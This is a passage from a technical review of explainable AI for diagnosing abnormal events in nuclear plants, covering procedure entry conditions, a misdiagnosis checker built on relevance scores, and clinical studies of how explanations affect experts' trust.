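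The last list would probably be the most useful in a control room. It contains systems that operators check under the procedure but that play little or no part in the explanation, so checking them could provide evidence that the classifier had barely used. The lists would need careful labels, because an operator could easily take a match between two lists as confirmation that the fault exists, even though the matching system may still have normal readings.

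### A correct diagnosis before the alarms

Entry conditions can also be unmet because the classifier responds before the alarms do. In Cho and Lee's design, the alert can start blinking when the diagnosis model detects a departure from normal behaviour, before any alarm has sounded. A true/false table would then mark any condition that depends on an alarm as false, as it would have during PRO-AID's early warning of the letdown leak.

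Suppose, as an invented example, that a small leak makes the pressurizer level fall from 50% by half a percentage point a minute, and the low-level alarm sounds at 45%. If x is the current level, s the setpoint and v the speed at which the level is falling, the time until the alarm is

t = (x − s) / v = (50 − 45) / 0.5 = 10 minutes

A classifier that uses changes in the readings might recognise the leak within the first minute. For the next nine minutes, the operator would see a correct diagnosis next to an entry condition marked false. The graph in Cho and Lee's display would help by showing the level moving towards the setpoint. Engineers could also replace "false" with two results, one for a reading that is approaching its setpoint and one for a reading that is steady or moving away.

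That would not cover every case. Sensor noise can hide a slow change, and automatic controls can add water as fast as a small leak removes it. The level would then stay constant, and the condition might never be met despite the leak. The extra flow needed to hold the level would be a better sign of a leak.

The meaning of an unmet condition therefore changes with time, and Bayes' rule shows by how much. The odds that the diagnosis is right change according to

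new odds = old odds × P(unmet if right) / P(unmet if wrong)

where P(unmet if right) is the probability of finding the condition unmet when the diagnosis is right, and P(unmet if wrong) is the same probability when it is wrong. Suppose the classifier is right in 95% of the cases in which it diagnoses a small leak, so the old odds are 19 to 1. The other numbers in the table are also invented.

| Time since the fault began | Unmet if right | Unmet if wrong | New odds | Chance that the diagnosis is right |
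|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 80% | 95% | 16 to 1 | 94% |
| 30 minutes | 2% | 95% | 0.4 to 1 | 29% |

After one minute, the unmet condition hardly matters, because most small leaks have not yet triggered the alarm. After half an hour, the same unmet condition makes the diagnosis more likely wrong than right. None of the displays shows the operator how the condition's significance changes over time. Engineers could work this out by recording when each condition first becomes true in simulated runs of each event, but the runs would have to be longer than the one minute Kim and colleagues recorded, which is too short for many of the alarms in a slow leak to trigger.

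An early diagnosis gives the crew time to watch the right gauges, read the procedure and look for signs that the classifier may have missed, but it does not allow an operator to carry out the procedure before its entry conditions are met. Cho and Lee say their display is meant to help operators decide whether and when to enter an AOP. With an early diagnosis, "when" is harder to decide, and a table that distinguished "not yet" from "no" would help.

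### A second opinion without a referee

A separate check of the entry conditions avoids the main drawbacks of the other designs. The classifier keeps all its inputs, so the check does not reduce its accuracy. Engineers do not have to delete anything from the explanation, although Cho and Lee's coloured systems are themselves a summary. If the plant revises an entry condition, engineers can change and test one rule without retraining a network.

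Operators can also repeat the check by hand, without the classifier. The check is less independent when a sensor fails, because the classifier and the rules may use the same reading. A level gauge stuck at its normal value could both mislead the classifier and make a true condition look false. Cho and Lee's display shows a warning in grey whenever it finds a faulty sensor. The crew can also compare the reading with another gauge's.

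Showing the entry conditions gives the operator more to read when time is short. Each sub-procedure has around ten symptoms, so five candidates would give the operator about fifty conditions to consider, in addition to the alarms, the contributions and the time until a trip. Cho and Lee try to limit this burden by keeping everything on one screen and showing details only on request. However, an operator in a hurry may never open the list of other candidates, and would then miss a rival procedure whose conditions are all met.

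None of these displays helps the operator decide whether to believe the classifier or the entry conditions. The classifier may be wrong, or a condition may be met late, badly translated into a rule or based on a broken sensor. A cautious arrangement would have operators use the entry conditions to decide whether to start a procedure and the classifier to decide what to check next. That would respect the plant's rules, but it would not protect the crew from a wrong diagnosis when all the entry conditions for its procedure are met. To guard against that, the display would have to show the closest rival procedure by default, along with at least one symptom that distinguishes its event from the diagnosed one.

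Choi and colleagues expected AIDAA to reduce workload and human error but did not report a test with operators. Cho and Lee plan to connect their interface to a plant simulator and measure operators' situational awareness, response time and diagnostic accuracy, but no such evaluation seems to have appeared since July 2026. The relief valve example suggests that the evaluation should include a correct diagnosis with a symptom still missing and a wrong diagnosis with every symptom present. An operator who simply followed the true/false table would make a mistake in both cases.

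## Treating an unusual explanation as a sign of a wrong diagnosis

A warning that a classifier's explanation is unusual could also help an operator decide whether to believe the diagnosis. If a network normally diagnoses tube leaks from one group of measurements and has just diagnosed one from a very different group, the operator has reason to doubt it, whether or not the procedure mentions either group. Shin and Lee (2024), in *Ensuring Trustable Results through Misdiagnosis Detection with Explainable AI*, built a program to detect such cases. They warn that raw explanations might confuse operators, because the relevance scores could differ from the operators' own understanding of the fault. Their program passes the scores to a second classifier, the checker, which classifies the diagnosis as trustworthy or not. *VODCA* applies a similar idea to industrial process monitoring, using class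 activation maps (the family of methods that includes Grad-CAM) to verify a diagnosis.

### Learning the usual explanation for each event

Shin and Lee assume that correct diagnoses of the same event have consistent relevance scores, and that wrong diagnoses have scores that do not fit the usual pattern for the diagnosed event.

The checker needs example explanations for both correct and wrong diagnoses, but a well-trained network makes few mistakes on its own training data. Shin and Lee therefore used the network's second-best diagnosis as a stand-in for a mistake. Suppose the plant has a tube leak, and the network ranks a tube leak first and a charging line break second. LRP can start from the score of any class, so it can explain both. Starting from the tube leak gives an example labeled "tube leak". Starting from the charging line break shows which measurements would have supported that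 wrong answer, and this example is labeled "misdiagnosis". The checker thus has 16 classes, one for each of the 15 abnormal events and one for misdiagnosis.

Shin and Lee give the ratio of first to second diagnoses as 1 to ½, which seems to mean one misdiagnosis example for every two correct ones. The checker is a LightGBM model, which builds many small decision trees in sequence, each correcting some of the errors left by the earlier ones. It uses only the relevance scores, and the diagnosis passes if it predicts the same event as the network. If its output is the misdiagnosis class, or presumably a different event, it flags the diagnosis as untrustworthy.

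A second-best diagnosis differs from a real mistake because the classifier scored another event higher. LRP's relevance scores add up to roughly the score it starts from. If it started from probabilities of 0.95 and 0.03, the first set of relevance scores would total about thirty times as much as the second. The checker could then tell them apart by size, without learning which measurements were involved. In a real misdiagnosis, the wrong event has the highest score, and its relevance total may be just as large as in a correct diagnosis. Engineers could keep the checker from relying on size by rescaling every set of scores to the same total, a step that Shin and Lee do not mention.

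The stand-in can also be identical to a correct explanation. In the first version of the invented classifier, the score for event A was 4T and the score for event B was −2L, where T is the temperature deviation and L the level deviation. During event A the level is low, so B comes second with a score of 2, all of it from the level. During a real event B, the score for B is also 2, again all from the level. The checker would therefore receive the same relevance scores twice, once labeled "misdiagnosis" and once labeled "event B". The two explanations could differ more in a deep network, because how it passes relevance back depends on which of its units the readings have activated, but whether they differ enough would have to be tested.

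### A test with noisy readings

Shin and Lee used the same make of simulator and the same 391 measurements as in the flow-filter study. They simulated 49 severities of each of the 15 events, which gave 735 one-minute runs, and added 1% random noise to half of them. For the test, they simulated another 735 runs in the same way and added 5% noise. The diagnosis network was right in 85.76% of the test samples and wrong in 5,755. The checker flagged 5,068 (88.06%) of the wrong diagnoses and 3.15% of the correct ones.

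The counts of correct diagnoses in the next table are calculated by assuming that the test set had 40,425 samples, the number Shin and Lee give for the training set. The assumption fits, since 5,755 is 14.24% of 40,425.

| | Diagnosis correct | Diagnosis wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | about 1,090 | 5,068 | about 6,160 |
| Not flagged | about 33,580 | 687 | about 34,270 |
| Total | 34,670 | 5,755 | 40,425 |

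By the same arithmetic, the check flagged 15% of all diagnoses, and about 82% of those were wrong (5,068 out of 6,160). Among the diagnoses that passed, only about 2% were wrong (687 out of 34,270), compared with 14.24% before the check. Flagging the same number at random would have caught only about 880 of the errors, so the relevance scores did help identify wrong diagnoses.

The 82% depends heavily on how often the network makes mistakes. The next table keeps the checker's two rates, 88.06% and 3.15%, and changes only the network's accuracy. Every row after the first is hypothetical.

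| Accuracy of the network | Share of flags that are right | Errors among diagnoses that pass |
|---|---|---|
| 85.76% (the test) | 82% | 2.0% |
| 95% | 60% | 0.6% |
| 99% | 22% | 0.1% |
| 99.9% | 3% | 0.01% |

With a network that is right 99% of the time, nearly four out of five flags would be false alarms, and operators might soon learn to ignore them. Cleaner readings would probably lower the false alarm rate too, so the last rows may be too pessimistic. Even so, flags that are mostly right in a test with many errors can be mostly wrong in a control room if the network makes few errors there.

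Each sample covers one second, and there are about one and a half false alarms per one-minute run. If they are scattered, a display could ignore them by waiting for several flagged seconds in a row. If most of them come from one or two events, an operator facing one of those events would see a lasting warning that a correct diagnosis was wrong. Shin and Lee do not break the results down by event.

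The journal version, *An approach to validating abnormal event diagnoses with Explainable AI* (Shin, Bae and Lee, November 2025), reports that the method identified about 80% of misdiagnosed cases as untrustworthy, somewhat fewer than in the conference paper. It describes the check as an independent verification of the network's output. A separate model checks the output, but all of that model's information comes from the network being checked.

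### Simpler warnings to compare it with

The network already gives a probability for each diagnosis, and a low probability might warn of an error. A fair comparison would flag the 6,160 test diagnoses with the lowest probabilities and count how many of the 5,755 errors were among them. If that count were close to 5,068, engineers could do without the relevance scores and the checker. Shin and Lee do not report this comparison.

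Researchers in other fields have compared explanations with the classifier's own confidence. *Efficiently Computing Compact Formal Explanations* (2024) studies explanations that list enough of the input to guarantee that small changes to the rest won't change the network's answer. Its experiments used 500 correct and 500 wrong classifications of handwritten digits, and the same numbers for traffic signs. The size of the explanation was competitive with the network's confidence at separating correct answers from wrong ones. This is encouraging for explanations as a source of warnings, but it also shows that confidence alone was a strong baseline. *Neurosymbolic Artificial Intelligence for Robust Network Intrusion Detection* (2025) describes two versions of a second model that estimates how uncertain a classifier is, one using the classifier's probabilities and the other using SHAP values for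 the predicted class. The same pair of models would suit a test in the nuclear field.

*MetaErr* (2026) uses a still simpler design that omits both. A second network receives the same inputs as the first and learns from labeled examples to predict whether the first network's answer is right. It needs no access to the first network's internals. In a plant, the second network might learn that the diagnosis network is often wrong when a certain pressure is falling slowly.

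These models learn from real mistakes, as does the failure predictor in *Medical AI Encodes a "Feeling of Error"* (2026). That predictor uses signals from inside networks that outline cancers in medical images, and it learns from examples labeled as correct outlines or failures. Shin and Lee could have done something similar, because adding 5% noise to their training runs would presumably have produced thousands of real misdiagnoses. Training the checker on those as well as on second-best diagnoses would show how well the second-best diagnoses substitute for real mistakes.

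### Noise and unfamiliar events

The test errors seem to come largely from the added noise, since the test runs otherwise came from the same process as the training runs. The network may be especially sensitive to noise because it also receives the change in each reading. If two readings have independent noise with a standard deviation of 5%, the noise in their difference has a standard deviation of about 7% (5 × √2). For a measurement that is nearly constant, the change would be almost entirely noise.

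*LiteInception* (2026), on fault diagnosis in general aviation, describes how relevance in a faithful explanation should spread from a few sensors and moments to many as noise destroys the features the network relies on. The checker may have learned to recognise this spread. It passed nearly 97% of the correct diagnoses in the test, even though they also had 5% noise, so it was not simply reacting to noise. But it may have been detecting the samples in which noise had damaged the measurements the network relies on most. If so, it would be of little use against errors with other causes.

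Random noise is also one of the easier problems to treat directly. If the noise is independent from one second to the next, averaging 25 readings of a steady measurement reduces it from 5% to 1% (5 / √25), which was the noise level in half the training runs. Averaging takes time and blurs fast changes, but it might prevent many of the errors that the checker is meant to catch. It would not help with a stuck sensor or a fault missing from the network's list.

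The checker can miss an unlisted fault, as when the invented classifier mistakes event C for event A. The classifier's score for A is 4 in both events, all from the temperature. The two sets of relevance scores are identical, so no checker that receives only those scores could distinguish the mistake from the correct diagnosis.

Real networks may behave better than this example, but experiments with image networks also give reason for caution. *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (2020) found that when a network was given a kind of image it had not been trained on, its explanations were similar to those of a network trained on that kind, so they gave little sign that the images were unfamiliar. It also found that some methods that add up only positive contributions gave explanations that did not depend on the network's higher layers. Those layers are closest to the final answer, so such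 explanations are unlikely to reveal a wrong answer. This is a possible objection to feeding a checker the positive-only LRP scores that the laboratory used for its filtered display. The journal version of the checker uses LRP-epsilon, the ordinary formula, which keeps the evidence against a diagnosis.

### Reasons that are wrong every time

The checker compares an explanation with the network's own past explanations, not with the operator's procedure. If a network has always recognised tube leaks from a feedwater heater, its diagnosis will pass when it does so again, even though the heater is not in the procedure's entry conditions. If the same network recognised a leak from the pressurizer level, as the procedure recommends, the checker might flag the diagnosis because the explanation was unusual.

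Shin and Lee's checker tests only whether the causes are usual, although they write of "appropriate causes". Passing a familiar explanation is reasonable if the heater's temperature really does change during a leak, but dangerous if the network has learned a pattern that exists only in the simulator. Essential service water, a leading system for two unrelated faults in the flow-filter study, may be an example. If it scored highly in most runs, a checker trained on that network would learn it as part of the normal explanation for both faults. Li and Groth (2026) point out in *Toward Trustworthy Diagnostic Reasoning for AI-Based Fault Diagnosis in Safety-Critical Systems* that two models can give the same correct diagnosis while one follows the physical mechanism and the other relies on a shortcut in the data. They want engineers to evaluate the reasoning separately from the accuracy.

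Pathologists face the same limit with trust scores, which rate a prediction by comparing it with samples that the network represents similarly. According to *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (2026), such a score may be high even when an image artifact drove the prediction. The review recommends setting the threshold separately for each site or scanner and comparing the scores with known errors. A nuclear plant would need a similar adjustment, because a checker trained on simulator data could flag ordinary differences between the simulator and the plant as signs of misdiagnosis.

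### Checking the explanation before filtering it

The laboratory has responded in two ways to the concern that explanations may confuse operators. The flow-model filter removes the parts of an explanation that have no physical path from the diagnosed fault, while the checker uses the whole explanation to look for signs of error. These designs conflict if a display removes an odd measurement without notifying the operator, because that measurement may have been the best sign that the diagnosis was wrong.

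In the earlier example of a service water fault diagnosed as a tube leak, a checker that received the filtered scores would have little to flag. If it received the unfiltered scores, it could warn the operator even though the service water readings never appeared on the map. The display could then show the warning beside the filtered map. The pathology review similarly recommends inspecting low-trust predictions together with their relevance maps.

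An operator who sees only a flag still doesn't know which procedure to try instead. The flag is more useful alongside the entry conditions, because each can catch mistakes that the other misses. In the relief valve example, the entry conditions would have given no warning against a wrong diagnosis of the leak into the cooling water, but an unusual explanation might have. In event C, the explanation is usual, but the unmet entry condition reveals the mistake. Cho and Lee's display shows seven kinds of information, but a flag for unusual explanations is not one of them.

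The wording of the result also matters. Shin and Lee call a diagnosis that passes "trustworthy", but about 2% of those diagnoses were wrong in a test that contained only listed events. Nobody has measured the error rate for unlisted events. A display that warned about unusual explanations and otherwise showed nothing would not label any diagnosis trustworthy, and would leave the operator with a reason to check the procedure.

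## Clinicians whose written criteria differ from the model's reasons

Nobody has tested whether nuclear operators trust a diagnosis more when its explanation matches their procedure. Doctors and medical technicians also classify by published criteria, and several research groups have watched them work with explanations. Such tests are rare even in medicine. *Examining explainable artificial intelligence in TNM staging with PET-CT* (Baskerville, Willaime and colleagues, 2026) cites a review in which only 22% of studies of explainable AI involved users. Of those, 23% involved experts in the field, or about one study in twenty overall.

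The tests measure three outcomes that are easy to confuse. Comprehension is how well people understand the system and its explanation. Trust is how willing they are to act on the system's answer. Appropriate reliance means accepting the answer when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. An explanation can increase trust without improving the other two.

### Three explanations of a cancer stage

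A PET-CT scan combines a picture of the anatomy with a map of where a radioactive sugar has collected. Tumours tend to absorb a lot of this sugar. Radiologists use these scans to stage lung cancer under the TNM system, whose published rules assign separate categories to the tumour (T), its spread to the lymph nodes (N) and its spread to distant organs (M).

Baskerville and colleagues recruited ten radiologists from eight British institutions, with an average of 14.7 years of experience. Each radiologist staged three patients. For each patient, they first staged the cancer alone, then saw an AI recommendation, and finally saw an explanation of it. They could change their answer after either step. Each patient came with a different type of explanation:

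- Input feature attribution marks the parts of the scan that most influenced the result, here with a heat map. The nuclear displays use this type.
- High-level concepts are patterns that a model has learned from its training data, here shown as a plot of features.
- Global algorithmic transparency shows the whole decision process, here as a decision tree that the radiologist could follow branch by branch.

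The researchers, not an AI, wrote the recommendations and explanations, using a consultant radiologist's reports. They altered one recommendation for each participant to provoke a disagreement. They wanted to compare the types of explanation without the errors that real explanation methods make. The study can't test faithfulness because there was no model for the explanations to describe.

| Explanation | More / equally / less willing to adopt than with no explanation | Median usefulness (out of 5) | Ranked first |
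|---|---|---|---|
| Heat map | 10 / 0 / 0 | 3.5 | 6 |
| Feature plot | 9 / 1 / 0 | 4 | 1 |
| Decision tree | 8 / 1 / 1 | 4 | 2 |

The rankings cover nine radiologists because of an interview error. The preference for having some explanation is clear despite the small numbers. All ten radiologists favoured the heat map over no explanation, which would have had a 1 in 1,024 chance of happening if each had been equally likely to lean either way. The usefulness result is much weaker than its p-values suggest. Baskerville and colleagues tested whether the scores were above 1, the lowest score on the scale, so the test shows only that most radiologists did not find the explanations useless.

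In the interviews, radiologists trusted the decision tree most because it resembled their own reasoning. A heat map can show that a lymph node mattered, but the radiologist still has to guess why the node led to one category instead of another. With the tree, they could compare each step with the one they would have taken, much as an operator could if a classifier worked through the entry conditions.

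The tree also took the most mental effort, and many radiologists felt that neither it nor the feature plot helped enough to justify the work. Most preferred the heat map because it was easy to use and fitted the way they already look for tumours. They asked for adjustable explanations, with more detail for difficult cases.

The findings on trust and cognitive load come from interviews, not numerical scores. Everyone saw the heat map first and the tree last, after only one case with each of the others, so practice or tiredness may have affected the comparison.

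Trust had little effect on what the radiologists did. Across thirty cases, only one radiologist changed a stage after seeing an explanation, which was a feature plot. In the cases with a decision tree, nobody changed a stage, even after seeing the recommendation. Baskerville and colleagues suggest that the radiologists may often have been able to tell from the recommendation alone which tumours the system had found, so the explanation added little.

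Some of the explanations showed that the supposed model did not follow the staging rules. In one example, the model used distance from the main tumour to assess the cancer's spread. The TNM rules depend on which lymph nodes and organs the cancer has reached, so distance is only a rough proxy. The radiologists often blamed such flaws on the explanation rather than the model, particularly with the feature plots, which they criticised as clinically irrelevant even when a plot had correctly shown that the model's logic was irrelevant. A designer who relied on such ratings might remove the explanation and keep the flawed model.

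### Sleep technicians and their scoring manual

The rules for scoring sleep are even closer to entry conditions. Technicians follow a manual from the American Academy of Sleep Medicine to divide a night's recording into 30-second periods called epochs and label each one as wakefulness, REM sleep or one of three other stages, N1 to N3. For example, a short burst of brain waves called a sleep spindle or a large single wave called a K-complex indicates N2. If slow delta waves take up more than 20% of an epoch, the manual recommends scoring it as N3.

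Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *A Clinical Decision Support System for Sleep Staging Tasks*, interviewed ten Korean technicians before designing a display. Eight had used automatic scoring programs but preferred to remove the predictions and score everything themselves. Eight of the ten wanted explanations they could check against their clinical knowledge. One said, "information from AI should adhere to the procedures that we were trained with".

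The researchers therefore designed the explanations around the manual, with weekly advice from one of the technicians. When the network predicts N2, the display draws boxes around spindles and K-complexes. When it predicts N3, the display marks each delta wave with a block so that the technician can count them. The researchers also edited the network's filters by hand so that each matched a recognised pattern, for instance by removing fast noise from the delta-wave filter.

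The display shows only the patterns relevant to the predicted stage, because the technician who advised on the design found the full set hard to read. This can hide evidence for another stage, just as the flow filter can for nuclear explanations. For example, if the network mistakes N3 for N2, the technician sees no delta-wave blocks.

The other nine technicians tested the display. When they agreed with the prediction and the marked regions matched the ones they considered important, they moved on to the next epoch with confidence. When they disagreed, the explanation often made the prediction seem more reasonable. One technician said they might have concluded that the AI was inaccurate if the explanation had not prompted them to look at the recording again.

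Some of these second looks were useful. Several technicians learned to recognise REM sleep from sawtooth waves, a sign that one of them usually ignored because eye movements are easier to use. Another noticed that the network mistook traces of sweat for delta waves, and began checking its N3 predictions more carefully. But a senior technician with strict standards for delta waves thought the display marked far too many regions, and so mostly ignored it instead of using it to check the predictions.

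The explanations did not help technicians catch errors. The network was wrong on 121 of the 392 test epochs, and the technicians detected 28.5% of the wrong predictions both with and without explanations. They changed 16.4% of the wrong predictions to the correct stage with explanations and 15.7% without, a difference that could easily be chance. Hwang and colleagues had expected wrong predictions to be easier to spot because their explanations would be visibly wrong too.

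Overall scoring showed some sign of improvement. Macro-F1, which gives each sleep stage equal weight, rose from 60.2 to 61.3 for all nine technicians, but the change was not significant. For the four with less than five years of experience, it rose from 56.8 to 60.6. The evidence for that improvement is borderline, and the paper reports its p-value as .05 in one place and .02 in another.

Hwang and colleagues concluded that the explanations made predictions convincing without revealing which ones were doubtful. This is plausible for a display that marks signs of the predicted stage. A stray wave that resembles a spindle can mislead the network, and a box around it may then mislead the technician in the same way.

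### Cutoffs from a manual and from a computer

The technicians' wish for familiar criteria also appears in psychiatry. In *Stakeholder Criteria for Trust in Artificial Intelligence–Based Computer Perception Tools*, Rai, Hurley and colleagues (2025) report on 80 interviews with clinicians, developers, adolescents and caregivers about programs that infer a person's mental state from phones and wearable sensors.

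One clinician wanted to know what criteria and cutoffs such a program would use. The clinician said criteria from the DSM, the standard American manual of mental disorders, would be "cool". If the cutoff came from the computer, the clinician would ask, "how did you get that? Why is the cutoff 15 and not 20?"

A clinician who asks why a network's boundary is where it is could ask the same about a cutoff in the DSM or an alarm setpoint in a nuclear plant. However, there are people who can explain why a setpoint was chosen, and a review process for changing it. A network's boundary comes from its training data, and often nobody can give a reason for its exact position. The clinician is therefore partly asking who is accountable for the number, which a relevance score does not show.

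Rai and colleagues call agreement with what people already believe a dominant factor in trust, but their counts support a weaker conclusion. Of the 80 people interviewed, 17 mentioned agreement with their own beliefs or experience, 22 mentioned agreement with other trusted sources, and 19 mentioned evidence of accuracy and validation. People were also describing how they expected to judge the programs, and they may behave differently with a real one.

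The researchers consider checking whether a program's answers match clinicians' own a sensible first test of a tool that may be unreliable, but they warn that it also invites confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that supports an existing belief. Many of these programs exist because researchers were dissatisfied with the DSM's categories or wanted to find signs that people overlook. Clinicians will gain little from such a program if they trust only answers they would have reached themselves.

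Experts can accept a prediction without accepting its reasons, though. *Explaining graph convolutional network predictions for clinicians* reports an experiment in which domain experts judged five cases that a network had correctly classified as Alzheimer's disease, mild cognitive impairment or normal. The experts accepted both the prediction and its reasons in 71% of the responses, and accepted the prediction but considered the reasons incorrect in 14%. In the tube leak example, an operator would also need to judge the prediction and its reasons separately.

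The remaining 15% of responses rejected a correct prediction. The experts' own diagnoses had been wrong 12 times out of 55, so the network was not always wrong when they disagreed with it.

### When agreement is evidence

A match between a classifier's explanation and the written criteria supports a diagnosis only if matches are less common among wrong diagnoses than among right ones. Suppose a classifier is right 80% of the time (odds of 4 to 1) and its explanation matches the criteria in 90% of its right diagnoses. The table shows how much a match should increase trust, depending on how often the explanations for wrong diagnoses also match. All the numbers are invented.

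| Wrong diagnoses whose explanation matches | Odds after a match | Chance that the diagnosis is right |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 12 to 1 | 92% |
| 85% | 4.2 to 1 | 81% |

In the second row, it would be a mistake to become much more trusting after a match. In the design by Koo and colleagues, every explanation matches the procedure, so a match is no evidence at all.

*Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (Chanda, Hauser and colleagues, 2024) tested explanations written in dermatologists' own terms. Dermatologists distinguish melanoma from a harmless mole by features such as grey patterns, or black dots near the edge of the lesion. Chanda and colleagues had 14 dermatologists label these features in 3,611 images, then trained a network to detect them. The network diagnoses melanoma if it finds at least two melanoma features, and its explanation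 names the features and outlines them in the image.

The program therefore uses the criteria to reach its answer, which is an advantage over a relevance map added afterwards. It can still detect a feature that isn't there. Its balanced accuracy, which gives melanomas and moles equal weight, was 81%.

In the experiment, 116 clinicians diagnosed images in three phases: alone, with the program's diagnosis, and with both its diagnosis and explanation. The trust and confidence averages in the table combine the paper's separate figures for images that the program classified with higher and lower certainty.

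| | Alone | Diagnosis only | Diagnosis and explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 66.2% | 72.3% | 73.2% |
| Agreement with the program | – | 77.1% | 79.5% |
| Agreement when the program was wrong | – | 63.0% | 67.9% |
| Confidence in own diagnosis | – | 7.5 | 7.8 |
| Trust in the program | – | 6.7 | 7.0 |

Most of the gain in accuracy came from showing clinicians the program's diagnosis. Adding the explanation raised accuracy further, but not significantly. It did significantly raise their trust and confidence. Clinicians also agreed with the program slightly more often, which improves decisions only when the program is right. Their agreement with its wrong answers rose by 4.8 percentage points, but the confidence interval (−1.2 to 10.9) includes zero, so the rise could be due to chance. There is no good evidence that the explanations helped clinicians judge when to rely on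 the program.

Trust also rose less than the paper's headline figure of 17.5% suggests. The average score rose by about 0.23 points, or 3.5%. The larger figure seems to be an average of the percentage changes in individual ratings, in which a rise from 2 to 4 counts as 100% and a fall from 4 to 2 as only 50%. Agreement with the diagnosis had a far larger effect, with an average trust score of 7.55 when clinicians agreed with the program and 4.80 when they did not.

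Chanda and colleagues also found that, when the program and the clinician gave the same diagnosis, clinicians trusted the program slightly more if it named the same features they did. The correlation was 0.087. It did not appear in the phase without explanations, so the effect was probably real, but it is far too weak to suggest that matching an operator's criteria would by itself produce much trust.

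The dermatologists had the same written criteria but didn't use them in the same way. On a scale from 0 to 1, the features chosen by two clinicians overlapped by 0.28 on average, and those chosen by a clinician and the program overlapped by 0.27. A clinician surprised by a feature in the program's explanation might have been just as surprised by a colleague's explanation.

*Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up with eye tracking, found a clearer benefit. In it, 76 dermatologists diagnosed 16 images each. Their accuracy was 79.9% with the program's diagnosis alone and 82.7% when they also saw its explanation. The difference was statistically significant, but it amounts to less than half an additional correct diagnosis per dermatologist. Thirty-four dermatologists improved, but 20 did worse.

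The researchers suggest several reasons for the different result. The new program was more accurate, and it showed only the feature it was most certain of, while the 2024 version had also shown uncertain ones. The dermatologists no longer had to rate their trust and confidence for every image. They also saw the same images first without explanations and then with them, so the second look may have helped.

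Explanations that do not use clinical criteria have also added little to diagnostic accuracy. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with an AI prediction. Adding a type of saliency map brought it to 88.5%, which was not a significant improvement.

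The same review reports an experiment with 118 people in which counterfactual explanations were easier to understand than LRP, the method behind the filtered plant map in the nuclear displays. Counterfactual explanations show how the input would have to change for the answer to change. Participants also trusted them more. The participants were not experts, so the result may not hold for clinicians or operators.

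### Explanations that lower trust

Familiar criteria can also reduce trust. In *The Impact of Expectation Management and Model Transparency on Radiologists’ Trust*, Ewals, Heesterbeek and colleagues (2024) asked 20 physicians in Dutch hospitals, most of them radiologists, to assess nodules (small growths) on seven chest scans. A network found the nodules and estimated whether they were malignant. Half of the participants also saw each nodule's diameter, solidity, margin and location, characteristics like those radiologists use themselves.

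The study measured comprehension, trust and use of the advice separately. Comprehension rose from 5.7 to 8.6 correct answers out of 11 after a tutorial on what the system could and could not do. Seeing the characteristics did not significantly affect comprehension. Trust fell significantly in the group that saw them, but not in the other group. The two groups did not differ significantly in how often they changed their assessments after seeing the AI's advice.

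Some participants noticed that the network gave different malignancy estimates for nodules with similar characteristics. Ewals and colleagues suggest that the loss of trust may have been appropriate, because the network may have been inconsistent.

The apparent inconsistency may instead have come from an explanation that was plausible but unfaithful. Two expert radiologists had supplied the characteristics, although the participants believed they came from the AI. The network may therefore have distinguished the nodules by something not on the list. A display limited to a procedure's variables could cause the same problem if the classifier had used another measurement.

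Giving people deliberately wrong explanations would show whether they notice the errors. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* describes such a test of a program that recommends insulin doses. The researchers shuffled the program's explanations so that patient characteristics appeared with the wrong contributions, then had experts remove any that might be plausible in a rare case. Clinicians made each decision alone, then with the recommended dose, and finally with the dose and a faulty explanation, without knowing it was faulty. If faulty explanations raised their confidence as much as genuine ones, the content of an explanation would hardly matter to their confidence. A nuclear version of the test could pair a correct tube leak diagnosis with the explanation for another fault.

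### From the clinic to the control room

Time pressure probably affects technicians and operators in similar ways. A technician typically scores an epoch in five to ten seconds, and sometimes in one. Hwang and colleagues removed a menu for choosing which brain waves to display because their adviser expected busy technicians to skip it. Operators usually have longer to diagnose an abnormal event, but they may be just as likely to skip the rival diagnoses in Cho and Lee's display.

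A short explanation need not take long to read. When dermatologists in the 2025 melanoma study agreed with the program's diagnosis, their eyes stopped at about 14 points per image, or about 17 when the display included an explanation. Each stop lasted about 0.3 seconds, so the explanation added about a second. However, the images came with only one main feature, whereas an abnormal procedure may list ten symptoms.

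The studies provide less evidence about teams, because the participants made their decisions individually. In a control room, a second operator may check the first one's reading, which protects the crew only if the two can make different mistakes. Shared advice makes people's judgments more alike. In the sleep study, agreement between technicians was 35 without AI and 77 with the AI's predictions and explanations, on a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect. Their accuracy also improved, so much of the extra agreement was probably on correct answers, but some could have come from technicians accepting the same wrong prediction.

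People can also come to trust a tool because others do. The clinician who questioned the computer's cutoffs told Rai and colleagues that seeing respected peers use a tool would help build trust. If a crew's supervisor accepts a diagnosis, others might therefore be less likely to question it, but none of these studies tested that.

In some of the medical tasks, the written criteria also largely define the correct answer. For example, a network that labels sleep epochs as N3 without using delta waves is right only as long as its substitute gives the same answer as the scoring manual. A leaking tube is more like a melanoma, which exists whether or not anyone recognises its features and which a biopsy can confirm. A mismatch with the procedure is therefore weaker evidence against a plant diagnosis than a mismatch with the manual is against a sleep stage, and operators who reacted as the technicians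 did could be too suspicious.

Operators have less freedom than clinicians to act on a diagnosis they believe. A dermatologist who finds an unfamiliar feature convincing can order a biopsy because of it, but an operator who is convinced of a diagnosis still needs a procedure's entry condition to be met before acting on it.

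## Experiments with air traffic controllers and plant operators

The work of air traffic controllers is closer to that of plant operators than most clinical work is. Controllers watch a constantly changing system and often have to decide before they have studied everything on the screen. Researchers have also tested what working controllers do when a machine's advice differs from their own way of solving a problem.

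In these tests, two aircraft are on course to pass too close to each other, which is called a conflict. A controller resolves it by telling one or both aircraft to change heading, speed or altitude. Several solutions are usually safe, and controllers have preferences among them.

### Advice copied from the controller's own work

In *Mismatches Between Automation and Human Strategies*, Westin, Borst and Hilburn (2013) call the fit between human and machine strategies "strategic conformance". They expected controllers to accept automated advice more readily if it matched how they would have solved the conflict themselves.

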